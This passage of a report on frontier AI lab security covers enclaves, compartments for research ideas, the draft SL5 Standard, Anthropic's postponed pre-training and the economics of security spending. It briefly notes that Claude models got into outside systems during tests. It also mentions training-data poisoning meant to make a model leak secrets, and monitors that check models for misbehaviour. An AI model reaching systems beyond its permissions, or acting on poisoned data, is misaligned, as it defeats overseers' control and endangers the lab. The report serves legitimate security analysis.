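Most of these controls run as software, so an attacker who takes over the right server may be able to switch them off. Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls that server may then be able to copy them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It runs the model in a protected area of the hardware, often called an enclave, that even the server's administrator can't read. In a typical design:

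1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server.
2. The machine that will run the model loads a program into its enclave.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
5. If both checks succeed, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the enclave can read.

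If an administrator changes the program to save the weights to a file, its fingerprint changes and it doesn't receive the key. The weights can then be stolen mainly by people who can change the list of approved programs, rather than by everyone who runs the servers. Two-party authorisation can protect that list, which changes far less often than staff use the model.

Enclaves also have weaknesses. An approved program may contain a flaw that lets an attacker extract the weights. Someone with physical access to the chip may be able to learn secrets by measuring its power use or tampering with its connections. The company has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Because a frontier model runs on many chips at once, the protection also has to cover the data passing between them.

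Chips with enclaves are already on sale, but experts still regard using them for frontier models as unfinished work. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked AI security tasks by importance. They put confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Confidential computing would use existing technology, but someone still has to design and build the module. Neither was among their top six for cost-effectiveness. Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 measures mentions encryption but not confidential computing, though the company did not list every control.

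A simpler idea is to limit outgoing traffic in hardware. If the only link out of a protected network physically can't carry more than 1 megabit a second, an attacker who controls every computer inside can't speed it up. The difficulty is mostly operational, because the company has to fit all its legitimate traffic through the same link.

### Why ideas are harder to hold

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories that RAND had used for weights. Most apply to both, but the researchers added six specifically for insights:

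- coaxing information out of staff in conversation;
- learning it from former employees;
- reading it over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the premises;
- surveillance from inside; and
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives away secrets.

In the first five, the thief only has to see, hear or remember something. A network filter can't detect any of them.

One reason for the difference is that some of the most valuable ideas are short. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and the researchers say its attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't rely on guarding a few large files.

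RAND's SL2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, which rules out many attacks on staff devices. Such a rule wouldn't work for ideas, because they are too widely spread and a thief needs only one copy. Many more people also need to know a model's design than need to handle its weights, since researchers have to improve the model and engineers have to make it run efficiently.

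Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. By that measure, someone who stole a year's worth of a leading lab's ideas could match its results with roughly a third of the computing power they would otherwise need.

Ideas lose their value as others discover them, which can take weeks or years. This helps a company decide what to protect. It gains little by locking up an idea that its rivals will probably find next month, and doing so makes research harder for its own staff.

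The new framework has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the protections in the matching RAND level and adds others. The researchers do not tell companies which level to choose, and a company may reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its ideas.

| Level | How it divides information | What staff would notice |
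|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal compartments | Very little beyond ordinary security |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training and rules about which channels to use |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, lists of members and separate confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for research, no removable drives, clear desks |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments; two people must approve access to the most sensitive ideas | Remote work only from approved places, travel rules, screening on leaving secure areas |
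| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected ideas, restricted travel, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels on published evidence and the judgement of 20 experts, most of it gathered around a workshop in May 2025. The experts agreed most on the first two levels, the danger from insiders, and the need for compartments. They rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering and approaches to former employees. Like RAND's earlier ratings, these ratings are expert opinions, not measured success rates.

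### What compartments cost

Compartments limit the damage one insider can do, but they limit honest researchers about as much. Suppose a lab divides 1,000 researchers into ten compartments of 100, each holding a tenth of its secrets. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of being an insider, the chance that the lab has at least one is still 63%. But an insider can learn only a tenth of the secrets, and any given compartment has about a 10% chance of containing one.

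Before the change, any two of the 1,000 researchers could discuss their work, which makes 499,500 possible pairs. Afterwards, only 49,500 pairs share a compartment, about a tenth as many. Most of the separated pairs would never have talked anyway, so research doesn't become ten times slower. But the lab does lose the occasional useful exchange between people who didn't know in advance that they had something to tell each other. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can list the ideas those exchanges would have produced.

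A lab can reduce the loss by drawing the boundaries around projects that have little in common. Managers, engineers who maintain shared computers, and others who work across compartments are harder to deal with. If 20 people belong to all ten compartments, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them is an insider who can take everything. ISL5 bans such memberships in the most sensitive compartments. The researchers acknowledge that this is particularly difficult in AI, where progress often comes from combining ideas from several areas.

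OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". Only staff formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which relays the Financial Times' 2025 reporting. The company had used tenting for its o1 model, then code-named Strawberry. City AM also reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no figures.

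By November 2026, the divisions had become physical. According to Constantin's summary of a later Financial Times report, OpenAI had "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices and kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff couldn't enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. A separate building keeps people without access from seeing whiteboards and screens or overhearing conversations, which a login system can't do, but it doesn't protect against people who are allowed inside.

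OpenAI seems to have compartmentalized its digital systems less completely. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people familiar with the company's practices who said that it kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

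OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. But after Hacktron's break-in, people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the press that the shared repository held algorithmic secrets. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing what each side counts as critical.

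A 2023 break-in at OpenAI gives clearer evidence of what an open culture can expose. An outsider took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, every employee could see information that an outsider thought worth taking, and one compromised account could have been enough to get it. Even informal need-to-know sharing, which costs little, would have reduced what the intruder could see.

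Stricter rules can drive researchers away as well as limit what they discuss. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used a fairly open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Researchers who can't talk about their work, travel freely or use their own devices may prefer a rival that allows these things. If they leave, they take what they know with them, so the rules can spread some of the ideas they were meant to protect.

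The experts in RAND's study generally agreed that the threat was real and that stronger security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the cost. Specialists with an intelligence background mostly considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

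Internal AI assistants create a newer problem for compartments. An assistant that can search all of a company's code and documents may reveal one team's secrets to a member of another, even if nobody intends it. A court filing in the Alfozan case alleges that he used such a tool at OpenAI to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. To prevent this, a company has to make the assistant check each user's permissions before it searches, and avoid training it on material that some users aren't allowed to see. Both requirements make the assistant less useful to researchers, who value it largely because it can search everything.

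## What strong security costs in money, time and research speed

Besides limiting conversation between compartments, strong security requires a lab to build secure sites, hire people to run them, give up some computing power, and wait for chipmakers to design suitable chips. Even once everything works, its researchers get less done each day. The most detailed plan for this kind of security is the SL5 Standard, a draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for labs that want to resist the most capable states.

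The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version of its draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds instructions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Security staff from frontier labs contributed to the draft, but no lab has to follow it. The draft describes what a lab would have to buy but gives no prices.

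The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab gains more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose less by cutting them off from the internet than a lab that depends on paying customers would. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called it an open question whether a model could keep answering users at all under SL5.

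### Buildings and equipment

The standard puts a lab's protected work on an air-gapped network. Every computer on that network, including researchers' workstations, must be in a Red Zone, a secure area built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms used to handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproofed barrier, with windows only where a safety code requires them. Each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices are banned, so all equipment is connected by cable.

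Red Zones also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals that a skilled spy may be able to decode. Within these zones, each rack of machines holding the most sensitive weights needs a second layer of shielding. These racks are specified to reduce signals by 100 decibels, which means cutting their power to one ten-billionth.

A lab may not need all of this, because Thiergart and colleagues let it choose which building rules to apply, depending on whether it wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of ideas. They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether the most sensitive machines need their own rack, room or building. Until then, a lab can't get a firm price. Adding shielding to a finished data centre will be harder than designing it in.

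### Specialist staff

The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and people at the top two levels also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A company with 5,000 employees would carry out at least 3,333 checks a year, or about 13 every working day. It needs a permanent team of investigators, and lawyers too, because California and Illinois restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff.

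Secure sites need people around the clock. If sensitive material lies outside locked containers, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes. Covering a single guard post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays.

The rules on escorts could cost more. Only staff at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people have to be present. Every computer on the protected network is in a Red Zone, so researchers have to enter one to use the network. If 300 researchers hold a lower clearance and one escort can watch five of them, the lab needs 60 escorts who have passed its strictest vetting. It could instead give the researchers the highest clearance, but in the draft that level is meant for the few people who look after the weights. One of these rules will probably have to be relaxed.

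Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, by Anthropic's figures, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment (making a model behave as people intend), monitoring and safeguards, and by 30 November was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic has not said how many of them will work on security.

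Their pay is a smaller loss than the work they would otherwise have done, because the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models. If 100 people each cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total is $100 million. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so their pay would be about 0.15% of a year's revenue at that rate.

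### Computing overhead

Some security measures use computing power. The standard calls for accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, to encrypt everything they send one another and to decrypt protected data only inside the chip. They must also check a signature on every program before running it. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much these measures would slow a model.

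Even a small computing overhead from security would be expensive at a frontier lab. According to thezvi, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. If security used up 1% of that, it would cost $8 billion, far more than the salaries of the security staff. But the overhead would apply only to machines that handle the protected models. If those machines did a quarter of the computing, the cost would be $2 billion.

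The restrictions on where a model can train may be a greater burden than the encryption. The standard keeps weights in Weight Enclaves, closed-off parts of the air-gapped network, and each enclave has to fit inside one facility. It prohibits network connections between enclaves at different sites. To send more data than an enclave's egress limit allows, staff have to carry it out on encrypted drives.

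Strict bandwidth limits are a serious problem for a lab that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Sending a 2-terabyte update through a link limited to 1 megabit a second would take 185 days. A courier could deliver it in a day, but sites that used to exchange updates every minute would then do so only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries for one type of training, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may not be feasible.

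Labs can already send ordinary research traffic between sites by cable, passing it through two encryption devices made by different companies so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. If specialists could show that such a link would withstand attacks by the most capable states, labs might be able to use it for training as well.

### Why some work has to start years ahead

Security features in chips take the longest to get, because the maker has to design them in before it sends the plans to the factory. A customer who asks after that has to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues found security gaps in the chips on sale when they wrote. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor, and the commercial security claims don't cover physical attacks.

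A lab can prepare chips, buildings and staff at the same time, so how soon it can switch SL5 on depends on whichever takes longest. If, for example, the chips took four years, the buildings two and vetting the staff one, a lab that started everything together would be ready in four years, rather than the seven it would need to do them in turn. The Task Force can promise a six-month switch because the lab would have finished all the slow work before the switch began.

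Starting early on strong security risks paying for protection the lab never uses, but a lab that waits may be unable to make up the lost years, however much it spends.

Judging from her work with AI companies, Thiergart thought the US clearance process was too slow for them, and that compartmentalising information as strictly as the government does would do prohibitive damage to productivity. She also thought it would be hard to move engineers to data centres in the desert, because none of them want to go, and that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain back to the United States.

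The standard instead requires a lab to check its suppliers more carefully. The lab has to keep a list of them, write its security rules into their contracts and their subcontractors' contracts, and buy critical parts from more than one company where it can. It must also inspect important hardware before use, with methods such as X-rays, and test a sample of its accelerators to confirm that the security features work. These steps add time to each purchase.

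Software is a large part of the supply chain too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has begun replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude is speeding up the work. This removes the danger of a volunteer maintainer giving in to pressure, but it creates new ones. New internal software hasn't had years of users finding its flaws, as a popular public program has. AI tools that search for bugs may narrow this gap. Hiring more engineers to write internal software also gives more people the chance to plant a flaw.

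The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total gives some idea of how much repair work a lab can face, but little indication of how dangerous the flaws were or how long they took to fix.

### What a researcher can no longer do quickly

AI researchers work largely by changing some code, running it, looking at the result and trying again, often several times a day. The SL5 Standard would slow many of these steps.

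| Task | On a typical research network | On a network that follows the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Try a new software package or dataset | Download it and use it | Wait while it passes through a separate screening area |
| Change code that works directly on the weights | Edit it and run it straight away | Test the code and get it signed first |
| Study a large record of a model's internal activity | Copy it to any convenient machine | Analyse it in the enclave, or take out a small summary |
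| Discuss a result with a colleague at another site | Start a video call | Write over the protected network, or travel |
| Check an experiment from home | Open a laptop | Go to a Red Zone |

Screening is slow partly because people have to do some of it. An automatic filter checks everything that comes in, from training data to code, for content designed to corrupt or mislead a model. It holds back anything suspicious for a person to review. If a lab brings in a million files a day and the filter stops one in a thousand, reviewers have 1,000 files to check. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, or a day's work for more than six people. The standard lets a lab review only a sample, which saves time but leaves more of the decisions to the filter.

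Data can still be unsafe after the wait. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available filters are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The screening area stops outside data from reaching the protected systems unchecked, but a carefully poisoned dataset could still pass the check.

Approvals add to the delay. A researcher might need one to run an experiment, use a tool, or unlock an account that the security software has frozen by mistake. If an experiment takes *T* hours and the approval takes *w* hours, the whole cycle takes this many times as long as before:

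slowdown = (*T* + *w*) / *T* = 1 + *w* / *T*

A four-hour wait makes a two-hour experiment take three times as long, but adds only 10% to one that takes 40 hours. The burden therefore falls mostly on short, exploratory experiments. Researchers can use some of the wait for other work, but they may lose their train of thought or decide that a small idea isn't worth the paperwork.

Safety research could suffer more than other work. Much of it involves testing the strongest available model in many ways, such as checking whether it can get around a monitoring system. The more people and programs a lab allows to do this, the more chances a thief has. Researchers who study how a model works internally may also need to export data that reveals something about the weights. The standard allows this research inside Weight Enclaves but bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't look at one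 result and immediately write the next test.

An air gap would also slow research if it cut researchers off from their AI assistants. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The figure comes from Anthropic's own index, but it suggests that losing AI assistants would have barely affected research in February and could now affect about a quarter of it.

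These arguments are good reasons to expect strict security to slow research, but they don't measure by how much. A lab could measure the slowdown by comparing how long similar teams took to finish an experiment before and after it introduced the rules.

### How the standard tries to spare researchers

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the burden of security by applying the strictest rules to as little work as possible. Only systems that need direct access to the weights go in a Weight Enclave. The rest of the air-gapped network has looser rules, and researchers can run new code there without a full human review if they confine it to a machine with few permissions. Thiergart and colleagues expect much of this code to come from AI models that design and run their own experiments.

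The benefit depends on how much work has to touch the weights. If a share *s* of the work takes *k* times as long, and the rest continues at its old speed, the total time is:

total time = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*

If 10% of the work happens in the enclave and takes three times as long, the total time rises by 20%. If all the work had to happen there, the total would triple. The 20% estimate assumes no slowdown on the rest of the network, which is too optimistic because that network still has an air gap and screened data. If work outside the enclave took 20% longer, the total would rise by 38%.

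Researchers also have to share the enclave's limited connection. Exporting 10 gigabytes of a model's internal activity at 1 megabit a second would take about 22 hours, during which nobody else could send anything. A one-megabyte summary would take eight seconds. The standard therefore encourages labs to process results inside the enclave and send out only what people need. For example, a model inside the enclave might write a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would then carry out.

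Another suggestion is to keep a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, inside the enclave. If nine-tenths of the model's output is reasoning, this cuts outgoing traffic to a tenth. But safety researchers often read the reasoning to check whether a model is misbehaving, and they would have to do that inside the enclave.

The standard also lets a lab keep a protected office in a city such as San Francisco, connected to a distant data centre by encrypted links. Engineers don't have to move near the data centre, but they must work in a windowless room without their phones.

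### The training run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic has disclosed the clearest real example so far of security slowing a lab's work. In the public version of its stock market filing, dated 26 October 2026, it said it had delayed the pre-training of a new frontier base model by more than a month. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model and produces the base model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company wanted more time to guard against the theft of its weights and intellectual property. Anthropic postponed the start of this training, although the headline suggests it stopped training already under way.

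On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of the essay.

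The two announcements probably describe the same delay. Both concern the start of pre-training for a new model and give weight security as a reason, and six weeks fits "more than a month". The main difference is that Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. A company that decided in October to postpone a run planned for November would have had time to mention it in the filing. Tech Trenches also treats them as one delay, but this is the blogger's inference. Adding the two together to get more than ten weeks would probably count the same weeks twice.

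Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival and about an eighth of a 12-month lead over a Chinese one.

A delay loses more progress when research is moving faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks would mean losing as much progress as Anthropic made in about 12 weeks a year earlier. But smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and the company can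 use the idle computers for other work.

#### What the delay might cost in money

Amodei wrote of "costly delays", which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links to withholding models from both internal use and sale. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus warns that safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. Neither article gives the cost of the postponed training run.

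Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is roughly $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, delaying its release by the full six weeks would lose the company about $0.8 billion in sales. The 10% is invented, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. thezvi reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing raised another $81 billion. It could therefore easily afford to lose those sales, but it could not buy back six weeks of lead over its rivals.

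Investors did not seem troubled. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the essay and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. That gain does not measure how much investors valued the extra security. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which the company had not confirmed, had also spread over the weekend and may have affected the price.

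#### Whether the delay was real

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original date and won't see when training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between two stages of work. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

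There is still good reason to think that Anthropic's delay was real. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, and staff who knew that the delay was fake could expose it. Anthropic has also described how it is using the time. According to Mathur, it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar systems. It is uncertain how much of the six weeks to attribute to security, since the time was also used for alignment work and the company may have had other reasons to wait.

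The company could also extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argues instead for going slowly enough to build AI safely.

Weak security can also slow a lab down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests partly to a failure of operational security. NDTV reports that the company suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments after test failures of this kind. A fair comparison of strong and weak security should include those lost weeks, because a lab that skips prevention may have to make repairs later.

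### When staff run out of patience

Slow procedures can also create new weaknesses. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort of each rule against its benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that people are willing to make only so much effort, which they called a compliance budget. Each rule uses up some of this budget, and when none is left, people start to ignore rules or work around them.

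Suppose a researcher will put up with 30 minutes of security procedures a day. Entering a secure area takes 10 minutes, logging in takes five, and checking colleagues' requests for access takes 10. The company then adds a 10-minute procedure, bringing the total to 35. The researcher can't skip the locked door, so they start approving requests without reading them. The new procedure may be sensible in itself and still leave the weights less secure, because it has weakened two-party authorisation.

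Staff patience with security rules has no exact limit. It depends on whether a rule seems reasonable, whether managers follow it, and how urgent the work is. The study's seventeen interviews can't show how much staff at an AI lab would tolerate, but the findings are a reason not to judge each measure separately, since staff experience all of them together.

More recent evidence fits the idea that busy staff have little attention to spare for a security task that interrupts their work. For example, Ho and colleagues recorded very short visits to their phishing training pages, though some staff may have thought they already knew the lesson.

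In an AI lab, the likely workarounds would undo the most expensive protections. A researcher who can't export a result might photograph the screen or copy the numbers onto paper. One who can't hold a video call in a Red Zone might discuss the project on a personal phone in the car park. Two colleagues in different compartments might run each other's experiments rather than wait for permission. None of them means harm, but each moves protected information outside the lab's control.

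Attackers can exploit the same frustration. A caller who claims to be from the security team and offers to clear a stuck approval is more believable if approvals really do get stuck. An employee who has bypassed a rule may also hesitate to report a suspicious call for fear that an investigation will uncover the workaround.

Using equipment from several suppliers protects a lab from a flaw in one product, but NIST warns, in guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, that the extra complexity can lead to errors and unauthorised settings. In the same guidance, NIST notes that some insider crimes follow a long period of resentment at work. Rules that staff find pointless could add to that resentment, though NIST does not make this connection.

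A company can limit the effort that security demands of its staff. Before adding a rule, it can remove an old one that takes as much effort to follow. It can approve common types of experiment in advance, so that researchers wait only for unusual ones, and give them a fast way to ask for an exception. It can also choose measures that staff hardly notice, such as automatically tying sessions to a laptop.

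Hardware limits don't rely on patience. A tired researcher may approve a request without reading it, but can't make a 1-megabit link carry more data. A link that is too slow for the work will still frustrate staff, who may start carrying drives in and out to avoid it. The lab therefore needs to ask its researchers what they have to send, and ask again when their work changes.

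## How developers decide how much security to buy

Strong security costs money and slows research, so a developer has to decide how much is worth having. Economists usually treat this as a trade-off between what a company spends on protection and what it can still expect to lose. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They had ordinary companies in mind, with assets such as customer lists and strategic plans, but their model also shows why an AI developer may sensibly buy less security than the public would want.

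### The Gordon-Loeb model

Call the company's loss from a theft *L*, its spending on extra security *z*, and the chance of a theft after that spending *S*(*z*). The company chooses the *z* that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

total expected cost = *S*(*z*) × *L* + *z*

Spending more lowers the first term and raises the second. The company should keep spending until another dollar cuts its expected loss by only a dollar.

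Where it stops depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. The simplest formula that Gordon and Loeb used is:

*S*(*z*) = *v* / (*az* + 1)

Here *v* is the chance of a theft with no extra spending, and *a* measures how effective the spending is. Spending 1/*a* halves the original risk, and spending twice that cuts it to a third. With this formula, the best amount to spend is:

*z** = (√(*vaL*) − 1) / *a*

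Suppose that *v* is 20%, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion, and that the first $100 million of spending halves the risk. Then *vaL* is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the best amount to spend is 3.47 times $100 million, or about $347 million. That spending leaves a 4.5% chance of a theft. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

Now suppose the same theft would cost society $100 billion, including the company's own $10 billion. The rest might fall on victims of the stolen model's misuse, or on a country that loses a military advantage. For society, the best amount to spend on security is about $1.31 billion, which leaves a risk of 1.4%.

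| Spending | Chance of theft | Total expected cost to the company | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $2.00 billion | $20.0 billion |
| $100 million | 10% | $1.10 billion | $10.1 billion |
| $347 million | 4.5% | $0.79 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $1 billion | 1.8% | $1.18 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $1.31 billion | 1.4% | $1.46 billion | $2.7 billion |

A company that stops at spending $347 million on security is acting in its own financial interest, because raising that to $1.31 billion would cost it another $967 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $306 million. Society's expected loss would fall by about $3.1 billion, but most of that benefit would go to people who don't pay for the company's security.

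The gap can be wider if security is expensive. If it took $5 billion to halve the risk, the company would do best to spend nothing extra, because its whole expected loss is only $2 billion. Society would still be better off if the company spent the $5 billion.

The hardest part of deciding how much security to buy is estimating how much risk each measure removes. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, suggest that a company list its sets of information, estimate the value and vulnerability of each, and then estimate how much the next $1 million spent on protecting each would save. They acknowledge that no procedure gives a certain answer. AI developers have even less evidence to work with, because few thefts are known.

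### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, with either of the two formulas they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% (exactly 1/*e*) of its original expected loss on security. With the formula above, the limit is 25%. In the example, the company spends 17% of its $2 billion expected loss.

Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the rule holds for any "log-convex" formula, meaning one in which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This is a reasonable assumption if a company's protections work independently and it buys the best-value ones first.

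The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best spend *z**. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of what is left. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, which means that the original expected loss *vL* was at least *R* × *e*^(*z**/*R*). Writing *u* for *z**/*R* gives:

*z** / *vL* ≤ *u* × *e*^(−*u*)

The right-hand side is largest when *u* is 1, where it equals 1/*e*.

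The 37% rule can fail if later dollars work better than earlier ones. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but in which the best spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best spend came arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples involve threats that a company can eliminate by spending enough. If $1.9 billion would eliminate a $2 billion expected loss, and every dollar contributed equally, the company should spend $1.9 billion. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept that the rule does not always hold.

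The 37% limit therefore does not necessarily apply to AI developers. Gordon and Loeb said that their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed that a company cares only about average costs, but one that fears ruin should spend more. They also assumed that even a small sum buys some protection, and that spending does not affect how often attackers try. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, allows for attacks that arrive in bursts.

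### Attackers who respond to the defence

A thief who fails can try again, and one who expects a large prize can afford many attempts. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added such an attacker to the model. Each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds independently with probability *s*, and a success is worth *G*. The attacker makes as many attempts as are worth their cost, and gives up altogether only if:

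*s* ≤ 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*)

The defender knows this and chooses its spending accordingly. Ebel and Mitra found that it should generally spend substantially more than the original model recommends. The best amount can also jump sharply after a small change in the system's initial vulnerability.

The earlier example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the 20% is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds, each attempt costs the thief $50 million, and the weights are worth $10 billion to both the thief and the company.

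| Company's spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts worth making | Chance of theft | Total expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 17 | 98% | $9.8 billion |
| $347 million | 4.5% | 48 | 89% | $9.3 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.95% | 68 | 48% | $6.8 billion |
| $3.9 billion | 0.5% | None | 0% | $3.9 billion |

Moderate spending achieves little here because the thief responds by trying more often. The company does best by spending $3.9 billion, the point at which the thief gives up. That is about 11 times what the original model recommended.

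A state might value the weights far more than the company does. If they were worth $100 billion to the state, the company would have to spend about $40 billion to deter the theft, four times what it stands to lose. The company would do best to spend nothing on deterring that state and concentrate on weaker attackers. But if the theft would cost society $100 billion, society would want the company to spend the $40 billion.

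These figures apply to an attacker that knows its chances of success and continues only while the expected return exceeds the cost. Real intelligence services may give up sooner because they have limited staff and other targets, or they may continue past that point for political reasons.

A defence against states may also have a threshold for a more practical reason. RAND warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so half of the measures needed to stop a state may not stop any. Those measures still hinder criminals and less capable states, but the benefit against the best attackers may arrive only with the last few. A manager who approves security spending one step at a time, and requires each step to justify its cost, might never fund those last measures.

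### Costs to others and competition

In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers warned that externalities, harms that fall on people outside a decision, may lead companies to underinvest in security even when they act rationally. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power planting a hidden backdoor in an AI model to use in a future war, which wouldn't hurt the developer's peacetime profits. AI policy researcher Brundage adds in his essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may be hacked without the public learning of it, so its reputation may not suffer either.

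Rival labs' security matters too, because a thief who wants a leading model can choose among several. Suppose three labs have equally good models and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one set gets out is 49%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to 37%, and a thief who then concentrates on the other two could reduce that benefit. If all three labs cut their risk to 2%, the overall chance falls to 6%. Lelarge found a similar problem in networks where one infected computer endangers the rest. Owners who acted strategically always invested inefficiently, and sometimes an owner had less reason to invest as more of the others did.

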